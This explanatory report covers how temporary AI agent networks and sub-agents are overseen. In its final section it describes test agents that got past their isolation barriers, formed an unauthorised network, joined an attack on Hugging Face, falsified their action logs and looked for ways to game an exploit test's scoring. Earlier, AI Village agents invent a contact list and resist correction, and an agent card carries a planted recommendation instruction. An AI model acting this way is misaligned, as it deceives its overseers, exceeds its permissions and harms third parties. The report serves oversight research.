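# Ephemeral AI agent networks and agent-to-agent coordination: what they mean for oversight, and how mature the current frameworks are

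## Temporary agents, the networks they form, and what oversight has to do

An ephemeral AI agent network is a group of AI agents that forms for a task, divides the work and disbands when it is done, often within minutes. The agents may all belong to one company, or they may have owners who don't know each other. Programmers already use such groups to write software in parallel. Governments, companies and researchers have begun to publish rules and designs for wider use.

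Such groups are hard to oversee because the usual methods of oversight depend on actors that persist. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a white paper from an American think tank, write that platform operators and regulators have so far been able to assume "clear user intent, identifiable actors, and bounded transactions". Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, make a similar point about companies, whose access systems and logs developed around staff, who stay for years, and software services, which run for months. An agent may exist for a single task. If a person has to register each agent before it acts, people will either skip the step or find it such a bottleneck that they run their agents outside the system. Anyone who can call a model's programming interface can start an agent, so a company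 has no list of its agents and has to search for them. Oswal and Cadeddu both work at Aurite AI, which builds control software for agents, so they have a commercial reason to stress these problems.

### Agents, instances and delegation

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, defines an agent as a large language model that runs in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and plans again. A program that only sends a model a prompt, or a fixed series of prompts, is not an agent under this definition.

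An instance is one running copy of an agent. It has its own task and its own working memory, which consists of the instructions, messages and results the model can see at each step. Many instances of the same design can run at once. Each behaves as a separate agent, but a flaw in the design will appear in all of them. An ephemeral agent is an instance that exists for one task and ends when the task is complete or its time runs out.

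An agent that creates or directs others is an orchestrator, and the agents under it are sub-agents. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding* (2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The main agent starts a sub-agent with a message describing the job. The sub-agent works on the same files as the main agent but keeps its own conversation. It reports back when it finishes, and the main agent may then give it more work. Because a sub-agent starts with only that message and whatever it can find in the files, it depends on the main agent to pass on what the user originally meant.

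Two or more agents form a network when they can affect what the others do or know. They can do this through messages or through a shared file or calendar, so two agents can belong to the same network without ever messaging each other.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The delegation chain is the sequence of hand-overs from a principal, through one or more agents, to the agent that finally acts. Tang and Saadé point out that the word "agent" can mislead because it has different meanings in law and computer science. In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for a principal, and their actions may bind the principal. In computer science, an agent is software that pursues goals by planning and acting. Calling software an agent therefore does not settle whether its promises bind the company that runs it.

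### What ends and what stays

A network can be temporary in its instances, its membership or its records. Most obviously, the agent instances may be short-lived. Agents may also join and leave during a task, even if every agent is permanent. The records are the logs, messages and shared files from which someone could later work out what happened, and they may last for years or disappear with the agents. In Codex, for example, a sub-agent's edits remain in the shared workspace after the sub-agent has gone.

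What agents leave behind can also do harm. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When another, Claude Sonnet, was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four searched for four days, while people repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find.

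These agents were long-lived and had persistent memory. Reid and colleagues attribute the agents' resistance to correction to both that memory and the file. Fresh instances might have been easier to correct, but they would have found the same file, since ending the agents would not have removed it.

The line between temporary and persistent agents is therefore less clear than the lifetime of an instance suggests. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agents, includes agents that run only on demand if they carry information from one session to the next, unless that information is "genuinely ephemeral". By this test, an instance that runs for two minutes and leaves notes for its successor counts as persistent.

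### A delivery in nine minutes

An invented example illustrates these terms. A repair firm needs a new pump at a customer's site by Thursday, and the pump is in a warehouse across a customs border. The manager types a one-sentence instruction to the firm's agent, which creates three sub-agents, one to order the pump, one to book an unloading slot at the site and one to arrange transport. The transport sub-agent engages a haulier's agent, which creates its own sub-agent to file the customs form.

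| Agent | Started by | Principal | Task | Running (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | the manager | repair firm | get the pump delivered | 0 to 9 |
| Purchasing sub-agent | orchestrator | repair firm | order the pump | 1 to 3 |
| Site sub-agent | orchestrator | repair firm | book the unloading slot | 1 to 2 |
| Transport sub-agent | orchestrator | repair firm | find and engage a haulier | 1 to 8 |
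| Haulier's agent | the haulier's booking system | haulier | arrange the carriage | 4 to 8 |
| Customs sub-agent | haulier's agent | haulier | file the customs form | 6 to 7 |

After nine minutes, all six agents have ended. The pump arrives on Thursday. Three weeks later, a customs officer notices that the form falsely lists the new pump as an item returning from repair, which would make it exempt from duty.

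This could have happened without anyone intending it. The transport sub-agent may have written "pump for repair job", the haulier's agent may have shortened this to "repair pump", and the customs sub-agent may have picked the nearest category on the form. Free-text hand-overs like these are a common weak point. Reid and colleagues cite an empirical study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents, including agents that withheld information or failed to ask for clarification. But the customs file would look the same if someone at the haulier had set up its agent to save duty, or if an outsider had tampered with a message on the way.

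### The four tasks of oversight

Reid and colleagues identify four practices that networks of agents make harder. *Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same problems from a network engineering perspective. The source and destination of a data packet do not show which agent is acting, for whom, under what authority or for which task.

Attribution means finding out which agents and principals brought about an outcome. Unless the haulier shares its account, the customs officer can probably identify the principal who filed the form easily, because that account is on it. Finding the cause is harder, and Reid and colleagues describe three ways the search can fail. The record may have gaps, or it may be complete and still not reveal the decisive step. There may also be no decisive step, because the harm came from several reasonable steps together, as may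 well have happened here. In the pump case, the record is also split between two companies, and neither can open the other's logs.

The agents' disappearance makes this worse, though perhaps less than the disappearance of human witnesses would. An agent's account of its own reasoning is poor evidence even while it runs, because the reasoning a model writes out does not always match what it acts on. The officer loses the agents' working memory, including the exact words each agent received. Most of what matters survives if the two companies logged those words. Without those logs, restarting the same model and asking it what happened would produce a new guess.

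Authorisation means making sure that each agent acts within a mandate from a principal. The manager asked for a delivery, but it is unclear whether that covered making a customs declaration in the firm's name. A sub-agent's permissions should in general be a subset of its creator's, but an agent that receives a request tends to treat it as already approved upstream, and the haulier's agent had no simple way to check. By the time anyone asks, the agents have disappeared and there is no permission left to withdraw. The opposite problem arises when a sub-agent outlasts the agent that created it. Had the orchestrator crashed in minute five, its transport sub-agent could have gone on booking. Reid and colleagues treat such orphaned sub-agents as a failure in their own right. The remedy within one company is to pass a shutdown signal down the chain, but if the chain crosses into another company,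 the two must have agreed beforehand to honour the signal.

Supervision means that people can see and understand what agents do, and stop them in time. (Reid and colleagues call this oversight, a word also used for all four tasks together.) A manager who looks in once an hour would have seen only the result of the delivery. Software can be quicker. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that a check before each action adds less than ten milliseconds and also produces a record in which later changes would show. The system that Oswal and Cadeddu describe checks a stop switch every time an agent asks for permission, so a stop takes effect at the next action.

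Even a fast check needs a rule that identifies the bad action, and the customs form had every field properly filled in, but with untrue information. Spending should be easier to check because it is a number, yet many companies lack even that simpler kind of stop. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by the trade publication VentureBeat in which 21% of enterprises could not halt such spending in real time.

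Evaluation means establishing whether the agents and the system they form are fit for their purpose, before and during use. The repair firm can test its four agents and the haulier can test its two. But agents that pass individual tests can still fail together, and Reid and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test the assembled system. In the pump case, that system existed once, for about four minutes. A later test would have to assemble a new group from the same designs, and the new group might fill in the form correctly. An evaluator can still examine the designs, the permissions and the rules for creating sub-agents, which outlast the group. The result will be an estimate of how often such groups fail, which is useful to an insurer but of limited help to the customs officer.

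### How fast the numbers grow

The pump delivery is small enough to draw on a sheet of paper. Suppose instead that each agent creates five sub-agents and that this continues for three levels. The first agent starts 5, those start 25, and those start 125:

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents.

Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the 156 agents here have 156 × 155 / 2 = 12,090. The delivery had six agents and 15 pairs. A fourth level would raise the totals to 781 agents and 304,590 pairs.

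Most of these pairs would never interact. If every agent exchanges messages only with its creator and the agents it creates, the 156 agents have just 155 links, arranged like a family tree. The larger figure matters when the agents share a workspace, because any agent can then leave a file that any other can read.

Evaluation is harder than even the number of pairs suggests. If each agent could only be right or wrong about its task, 156 agents would have 2¹⁵⁶ possible combined states, or about 9 × 10⁴⁶. Reid and colleagues note that the number of possible states multiplies in this way as agents are added, and that testers must also repeat runs because the same starting point does not always lead to the same result.

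Five sub-agents over three levels is only an illustration, and documented set-ups tend to be flatter. In one experiment in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding*, the researchers told the main agent to use up to 20 sub-agents and to give each its own part of the program. That makes at most 21 agents and 210 pairs of agents, with all the sub-agents on a single level.

### What short lives are good for

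Agents that end quickly can have advantages. To act, an agent usually has to present a credential, which is data that proves who it is or what it may do. A thief who steals a credential can use it only until it expires. Credentials in Oswal and Cadeddu's system expire within minutes, and the operator revokes an agent's access by not issuing the next one. Reid and colleagues recommend a fixed lifespan for sub-agents as a remedy for orphans. A new instance also starts with a clean working memory, which has some value because agents lose track of their task as a conversation grows long.

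How much protection this gives depends on whether the credential expires when the agent does. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards, finds that agents' access tokens typically last longer than those for human sessions and are more likely to pass through untrusted intermediaries. A token may remain valid all day even if the agent runs for only two minutes.

How much a time limit helps also depends on the kind of harm. Stopping an agent early limits damage that builds up over time, such as runaway spending or the steady copying of files. But the customs sub-agent ran for one minute and needed only one action, so a limit of nine minutes, or even two, would have made no difference to the form.

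### How much of this exists

The pump delivery is ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents, and they describe what they heard as a snapshot of mid-2026. Companies rarely designed their agents to coordinate. They had several agents but were not building systems to connect them, and the researchers had yet to see a company deliberately link agents across business functions through explicit protocols (agreed rules for exchanging messages). Programming was the exception, since commercial coding agents already start workers to handle parts of a job in parallel. In customer service, one agent might route a query to another, but it typically passed on the whole context in a single hand-off, and often only one agent was active at a time.

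The study thanks ten people for this consultation, which makes it thin evidence about industry in general, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. According to Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, only a small minority have them in meaningful production, and true multi-agent systems at scale are "rarer still". Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* examined 30 days of usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that users ran one or two agents at once. This finding concerns coding, the field where networks are supposed to be furthest along, though it comes from a single tool.

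The most recent figure is for agents that are open to strangers. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in April 2025, lets a company publish an "agent card", a short file at a standard web address that describes its agent to other agents. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports a search of 36.1 million internet domains that found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. The list of domains dates from March 2026, and the method misses agents that companies offer only to partners or through private directories. Even so, a repair firm's agent searching for a haulier this way would be unlikely to find one.

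By contrast, iStart's *AI agents are booming, deployments are not* reports a claim by the software company Databricks that its customers' use of multi-agent systems rose by 327% in four months. It also notes that Databricks gives hardly anything except percentages. Growth of that size from a very small base would fit with everything above.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a better idea of where things may be going. By June 2026, Codex accounted for 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's own workers generated across Codex and ChatGPT. The paper cautions that OpenAI is not a typical workplace, since usage is cheap there and everyone knows the tools. The figure also measures the use of agents, not how many of them worked together. Still, it suggests that an organisation can switch to agents quickly once cost and habit are no longer obstacles.

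Networks can also form without anyone planning them. Reid and colleagues observe that coworkers' separate assistants may already interact through shared documents, calendars and code, and that customers have begun to send their own agents to services built for people. In July 2026, test agents at OpenAI formed a network that nobody had authorised.

### Three questions about maturity

There is so little practical experience with these frameworks that it is easy to mistake a well-written one for one that works. Assessing a framework's maturity means asking whether its text is stable or will be replaced next year, who uses it and whether they use it for real work or trials, and whether anyone independent of its makers has tested that it does what it is meant to do. A framework can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

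The answers differ widely for Agent2Agent. Its specification has reached version 1.0 and defines 14 fields for an agent card, eight of them compulsory. Public use amounts to 310 cards by the count above. On effect, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found one card that passed the format check even though its description included an instruction that its agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests. Two people who labelled the cards separately both judged it malicious. The protocol also lets publishers sign cards, which can prove where a card came from but not that its description is accurate.

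Oswal and Cadeddu's design is at an earlier stage. Four of its five parts run in private pilots, the fifth exists as separate tooling, and they state that their paper is not an evaluation. Li and colleagues' work is earlier still. They have published a white paper with a list of research problems, in which they propose that communication networks treat each agent as a persistent participant with its own identity. Anyone adopting this proposal would also have to settle what "persistent" could mean for a customs sub-agent that runs for one minute.

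## Sub-agents created and ended inside one organisation's system

A network should be easiest to oversee when one organisation runs every agent in it, because that organisation can read all the logs, set all the permissions and stop any agent without asking anyone. It also avoids several problems from the pump delivery that came from the boundary between two companies, but it still faces the problems that come from delegation itself.

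### From one request to one answer

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the system behind the Research feature of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as it worked in 2025. A lead agent receives the user's question, draws up a plan and saves it outside its working memory, because the system truncates that memory at 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the plan could be lost. The lead agent then starts sub-agents, usually three to five at once, and gives each a written brief. Each sub-agent searches, assesses the results, searches again if necessary and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to start more sub-agents. Once it has enough for the report, a separate agent matches the report's statements to their sources.

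The quality of the briefs mattered a great deal. At first the lead agent wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

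Early versions also started 50 sub-agents for simple questions. Anthropic then wrote rules into the lead agent's instructions: one agent for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. A model can misapply such rules, so they are weaker than a limit enforced by the surrounding software. The lead agent also could not correct a sub-agent that had misunderstood its task, because it had to wait for the whole batch to finish.

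Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code is more exact about what a sub-agent receives. The sub-agent starts with its own standing instructions, the message the main agent wrote for it, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not see the user's conversation or the files the main agent has read. The exception is a "fork", which starts with a copy of the entire conversation. A fork is less likely to lose the user's original meaning, but it also inherits any mistake in the conversation.

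Sub-agents in Claude Code get their permissions mostly from the main session. A sub-agent has the main agent's tools, except for a few that Claude Code always removes, and a developer can remove more. If the user has put the main session into a mode that skips or automates approvals, the sub-agent runs in that mode too, even if its own definition specifies a stricter one. When a user grants a background sub-agent's permission request for the rest of the session, the grant covers the whole session, including the main agent.

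When the sub-agent finishes, its final report goes back to the main agent and the rest of its work stays out of the main conversation. Claude Code keeps a transcript in a separate file under the sub-agent's own ID. In most cases a finished sub-agent is closer to paused than ended, because the main agent can later send a message to that ID and the sub-agent resumes with its full history. Two built-in types, for exploring code and for planning, run once and cannot resume.

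The Chinese company Moonshot AI works on a larger scale. Its *Agent Swarm* gives a maximum of 300 parallel sub-agents and more than 4,000 tool calls per task. In one example, the system created 300 sub-agents to find the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. It has no predefined roles and, according to the company's April 2026 announcement, *Kimi K2.6*, creates its own specialists for each task.

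Moonshot trains the orchestrator to do this by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results, and leaves the sub-agents unchanged. The training has to stop the orchestrator from handing everything to one sub-agent or creating pointless subtasks that only give the appearance of work. The reward therefore combines the quality of the final result, the amount of real parallel work and the share of subtasks completed. Moonshot measures time by the slowest sub-agent at each stage, so splitting off trivial work gains nothing. The drawback for an evaluator is that the orchestrator invents the sub-agents' roles only after the task begins, so nobody can review them in advance, as a company can with the sub-agent definitions that its developers write for Claude Code.

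### What the extra agents buy

Anthropic found that a lead agent with sub-agents did 90.2% better than a single agent on its internal test of research tasks. It also found that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many, so the system with sub-agents costs nearly four times as much to run as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may come from using more tokens, as Anthropic acknowledges.

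Moonshot reports that its swarm raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 15.9% to 33.3% and finishes tasks about 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The speed figure seems to be for favourable cases. On BrowseComp, the number of steps on the slowest path fell by about 40%, which would make the work about 1.7 times faster. On cost, Moonshot's help page says only that swarm tasks use "significantly more credits" than standard ones.

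In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) from Google and MIT tried to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of using more computation. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total number of reasoning rounds, so the agents in a team had to share the rounds that a single agent could use alone.

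On these terms, using a team lowered performance by 0.3% on average, but the effect varied widely between tasks. A team with an orchestrator raised the mean score on financial analysis from 0.349 to 0.631, a gain of 80.8%. On a planning task set in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. On software repair, teams did 2% to 15% worse.

The agents' records suggest why. A financial question splits into regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, which different agents can research at once. In Minecraft, each step in making an object depends on the one before. A single agent could make one such object in three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the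 third agent's work was necessary.

Teams also tended to stop outperforming a single agent once that agent could complete about 45% of the tasks alone. The formula fitted to the results picked the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing, although it explained little more than a third of the variation in scores. The study tested only teams of up to four agents, and its strongest models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the current ones. If the 45% threshold holds, better models will need teams less often for the same tasks. The study provides little evidence about jobs too large for any one agent's working memory, which are the jobs Moonshot intends its 300 agents to handle.

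The controls that Reid and colleagues list include first asking whether a task needs an autonomous agent. Kim and colleagues' results support asking the same about each additional agent. A company that creates fewer sub-agents has fewer to supervise, and on many tasks it would lose nothing by doing so.

### How errors arise and spread

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of what goes wrong in these systems. The researchers collected 1,642 records of work by seven multi-agent systems, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. They and their expert annotators read 150 records closely and defined 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in how the system or task is specified, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. For example, an agent may ignore what another has told it, or guess when it should ask. The annotators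 agreed well on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

These failure rates don't predict how current products will perform, because the systems ran on older models. The rates also can't be used to rank the seven systems, which did different tasks. Better organisation helped to a limited extent, with a single workflow change raising one system's success rate by 9.4%. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that the agents within each system shared an orchestrator and a workspace. The findings are therefore more relevant to networks inside one company than to networks that cross companies. Even so, three of the 14 failure types (lost conversation history, a reset conversation and repeated steps) depend on a shared process. They may matter less in designs like Claude Code's, where each sub-agent has its own context.

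Kim and colleagues looked at how errors grow under different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Extra work compared with one agent | Error amplification in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | nobody; a program joins the answers together | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | every agent with every other | 263% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | the orchestrator with each sub-agent, plus some sub-agents with each other | 515% | 5.1 |
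| Centralised | the orchestrator with each sub-agent | 285% | 4.4 |

It would be easy to read the last column as meaning that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. It is in fact an estimate, based on the text in the agents' records, of how much extra work their failures to coordinate caused. A more direct measure divides the share of tasks that a team failed by the share that a single agent failed. Independent teams succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and single agents on 46.6%, which gives

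(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 / 0.534 ≈ 1.18.

So independent teams failed about 18% more often, and the study puts the ratio for teams in general at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Once the researchers controlled for efficiency and other coordination measures, the larger amplification factor no longer predicted performance (p = 0.658), but the ordering in the table is still informative. Independent agents cannot pass errors to each other because they never communicate. Their weakness is that nothing compares their answers before the program joins them, whereas an orchestrator can at least reject a bad one.

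An orchestrator can also spread an error, however. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked how much of a network an error reaches after one agent introduces it. In the paper's model, an error grows at first if

βρ(A) > δ,

where β is how readily an error passes along a link, δ is how readily agents get rid of it, and ρ(A) is a number that rises with how strongly the network is connected. For an orchestrator that exchanges messages with 20 sub-agents, ρ(A) is √20, or about 4.5. The agents would have to shed errors 4.5 times as readily as they pass them on. In the experiments, errors spread quickly through networks with a hub and more slowly through decentralised ones.

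This result and that of Kim and colleagues are both plausible, despite seeming to conflict, because the two studies measured different things. An orchestrator that checks what it receives will stop some errors, but if it is wrong itself, it will put the error into every brief it writes. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. In that study, a flawed first plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the errors they received.

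Asking several sub-agents the same question protects against errors less than it seems to. Reid and colleagues also cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Sub-agents that run on the same model, as they do by default in Claude Code, probably share even more of their errors.

### The contact list in the AI Village

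The four agents that spent four days searching for an invented contact list all worked in a system run by one organisation, AI Digest, though their models came from three companies. AI Digest could read everything the agents wrote, and its staff and visitors could talk to them directly, but this did not help much.

According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agents were trying to hold an in-person event for 100 people to celebrate "Resonance", a story they had written. They ran for two hours a day, and each wrote and organised its own memory. OpenAI's o3 had made up a budget and a phone before it made up the mailing list. Claude Sonnet created the empty file that seemed to confirm the list because it mistook o3's instruction to look the list up for an instruction to create a file.

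The agents then began to produce evidence themselves as they searched. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox but ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. Sonnet did something similar and added three venues. AI Digest's timeline *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, which includes an AI-written summary, adds that o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that did not exist. An organiser explained to the agents how they had come to believe that sign-ups had been lost: "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it". Reid and colleagues estimate that the episode took more than eight hours of every agent's time.

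The agents did not necessarily accept true information as readily. Google's Gemini had made an illustration for the story and emailed it to all the other agents, who ignored it. AI Digest was still trying to work out why only some information enters the agents' shared memory. The file probably made the list more credible because it looked like independent evidence. An agent that found the file could not tell that another agent had created it on request. Opening it would not have shown this either, because a failed export would also have left an empty file.

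Reid and colleagues consider what might have helped. A label on each shared file, recording who made it and on what evidence, would have shown that Sonnet had created the empty file rather than found it. But someone would still have to read the label, and Opus's rebuilt list could have carried an accurate one. A monitor for changes to shared files could have flagged a file with no source. Using models from different companies can slow the spread of an error, but the Village already did that. The Village eventually banned o3 after it had invented information for months.

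Replacing the four agents with short-lived ones would have removed their memories but created a different weakness, because each hand-over would depend on a summary. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, which draws on later observations of the Village, reports that agents often catch such mistakes within a session by checking their own action logs. But after enough summaries, only the conclusion remains, and the next agent accepts it as given.

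An optional feature of Claude Code could allow this. A developer can give a type of sub-agent a memory folder that persists between conversations, and every new instance starts with up to the first 200 lines of the folder's main file. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) recommends treating every such store as a trust boundary, which means checking what comes out of it as if it came from outside. That is sound advice, but the check depends on the evidence behind the note, which may have been lost when the agent that wrote it ended.

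### Orphaned sub-agents and confused deputies

A sub-agent and its orchestrator are separate instances, so the sub-agent can outlast the orchestrator and become an orphan. Once it has its instructions, the sub-agent can work without further help, so it can keep spending money and changing files after the agent meant to receive its result is gone.

Claude Code reduces the risk in an ordinary terminal session by keeping a sub-agent from finishing until any sub-agents it started have reported back. When a program runs Claude Code without a person at the terminal, a developer can instead let the lower-level sub-agents run in the background, where they may outlast their parent. They then report to the main conversation. A background sub-agent can also leave an ordinary computer command running after its turn has ended. An inventory of running agents would miss this command because it is not an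 agent.

In a confused deputy problem, an agent without the authority to do something asks an agent that has it, and the second agent complies. Suppose the repair firm's site sub-agent is allowed to book unloading slots but not to spend money. The building site's booking page lists a €200 fee, so the site sub-agent asks the purchasing sub-agent, which is allowed to make payments, to pay it. The purchasing sub-agent pays the fee. Neither agent has exceeded its own permissions, and the log shows a payment by an agent with the right to make one. The manager never approved the fee, which may not be genuine.

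Reid and colleagues note that this pattern is older than AI, but that language models are especially prone to it because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority behind an instruction. They also describe a variant that needs no existing deputy, in which an agent that is allowed to create sub-agents starts one with a permission that the parent agent lacks.

Claude Code lets a developer connect a sub-agent to an outside service that the main agent cannot reach directly. This keeps descriptions of the service's tools out of the main agent's working memory, but it does not limit the main agent's authority, because the main agent can still use the service by asking the sub-agent.

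Claude Code has two defences against false claims of authority. The first is a header on a sub-agent's report to the main agent, warning that any approval claimed in the report carries no authority from the user. The model might disregard this header. The second defence is firmer because the software checks permissions when an agent tries to use a tool, and it does not accept another agent's message as the user's approval. However, if the user gave a broad approval earlier in the session, the check will still allow the action.

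### The remedies and their gaps

An orchestrator can signal its sub-agents to stop if it shuts down in an orderly way, but not if it crashes, so the software that runs the agents needs its own list of what each agent has started. The signal also does not cancel an order that a sub-agent has already placed. Passing the signal down the chain is still a recommendation, but Claude Code already supports stopping individual sub-agents. A later message can restart a sub-agent that the main agent stopped, but if the user stopped it, Claude Code rejects such messages until the user revives it.

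A fixed lifespan would stop an orphaned sub-agent that never received the signal. Claude Code offers a version of this, an optional limit on the number of turns a sub-agent may take. However, turns vary in length, and one turn can start a command that runs for hours. The main agent can also resume a sub-agent that has reached its limit. A limit in minutes would be stricter, but it could leave work half done, for example with the pump ordered but no transport booked. Sub-agents that change things outside the system should therefore have a cleanup procedure as well as a lifespan.

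Limits on numbers are the most developed of these controls. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents below the main conversation and 20 running sub-agents at a time. The depth limit would permit the tree of 156 agents described earlier, but they could not all run at once. There is no limit on the total over a session, so if each sub-agent ran for two minutes, 600 could run in an hour. Resumed sub-agents and forks that the user starts can push the number running at once above 20, and one high-effort mode is exempt. These limits contain runaway spending and slow the spread of errors, but they would not prevent the €200 fee, which involved only two agents.

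Claude Code also keeps a separate log for each instance, as Reid and colleagues recommend. Each transcript records the sub-agent's tool calls, their results and its reasoning, so an investigator can tell two sub-agents of the same type apart. By default the software deletes transcripts after 30 days. The customs officer in the pump case noticed the false form after three weeks, leaving nine days to find the relevant file. The transcripts are also stored on the user's own computer, where the user could presumably edit or delete them. A company that wants reliable evidence would need to copy them elsewhere as they are written. Logging is closer to becoming a requirement than the other remedies, since AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, mandates a record of the full chain of actions.

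To counter the confused deputy problem, Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at every hand-over and checking it again before each sensitive action. Short-lived credentials are one technical way to narrow it. If the software checks only whether the purchasing sub-agent may make payments, it will let the fee through. It has to check whether the manager's original instruction covers this payment, which requires a reliable record of where the request came from. Claude Code's permission check is a shipped feature, but it looks for approval in the session's rules and the user's answers, and a broad rule can cover far more than the task at hand.

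The existing features are in everyday use, but they are settings in a commercial product, and their details change often. Claude Code enforces the 20-agent limit only in version 2.1.217 or later. Fork mode became the default in terminal sessions with version 2.1.232 and more widely with version 2.1.302. Users can raise the limits on depth and number. Moonshot presents its maximum of 300 as a measure of capacity, so it is doubtful whether that number should count as a safeguard. There is even less independent evidence. Cemri et al. and Kim et al. studied whether teams of agents complete their tasks, but neither group tested whether a stop reaches every sub-agent or whether a limit holds when an orchestrator keeps trying to exceed it.

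## The OpenAI incident of July 2026: test agents that formed an unauthorised network

Limits on the depth and number of sub-agents help control the networks a company creates deliberately, but in July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI formed a network that nobody had planned. OpenAI had started each agent separately to take a test and intended them to have no contact with each other. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

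Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the incident from the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

### Thousands of separate tests

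The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. Each agent gets one program and one flaw, and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each with a computation budget. The agents were temporary because each ended when it submitted an answer or used up its budget, although those with the largest budgets could run for days.

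About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, which would make those tasks impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents with larger budgets were also more likely to take part, presumably because they had more time to look for other ways to pass.

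The agents got past the barriers that separated them from each other and from the internet, and some falsified parts of the records of their actions. They communicated through a message board they improvised on an internal OpenAI service for installing software. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

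### Coordinators, assignments and vetoes

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. The successor became a coordinator, sending hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on to others. Wijk and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen agents, and nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

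This resembles the delegation chains in commercial products, except that no principal had given the first instruction. Most agents also didn't need an order to join in. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 were looking for information about how the test was scored. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. Newcomers could read what others were doing and pick a part of the work. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

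The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, claim a job as its owner, or VETO a proposal. Once, a file that a team depended on disappeared, and the agent that owned it did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to replace the file because only the owner was supposed to do that. It looked up how other agents had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

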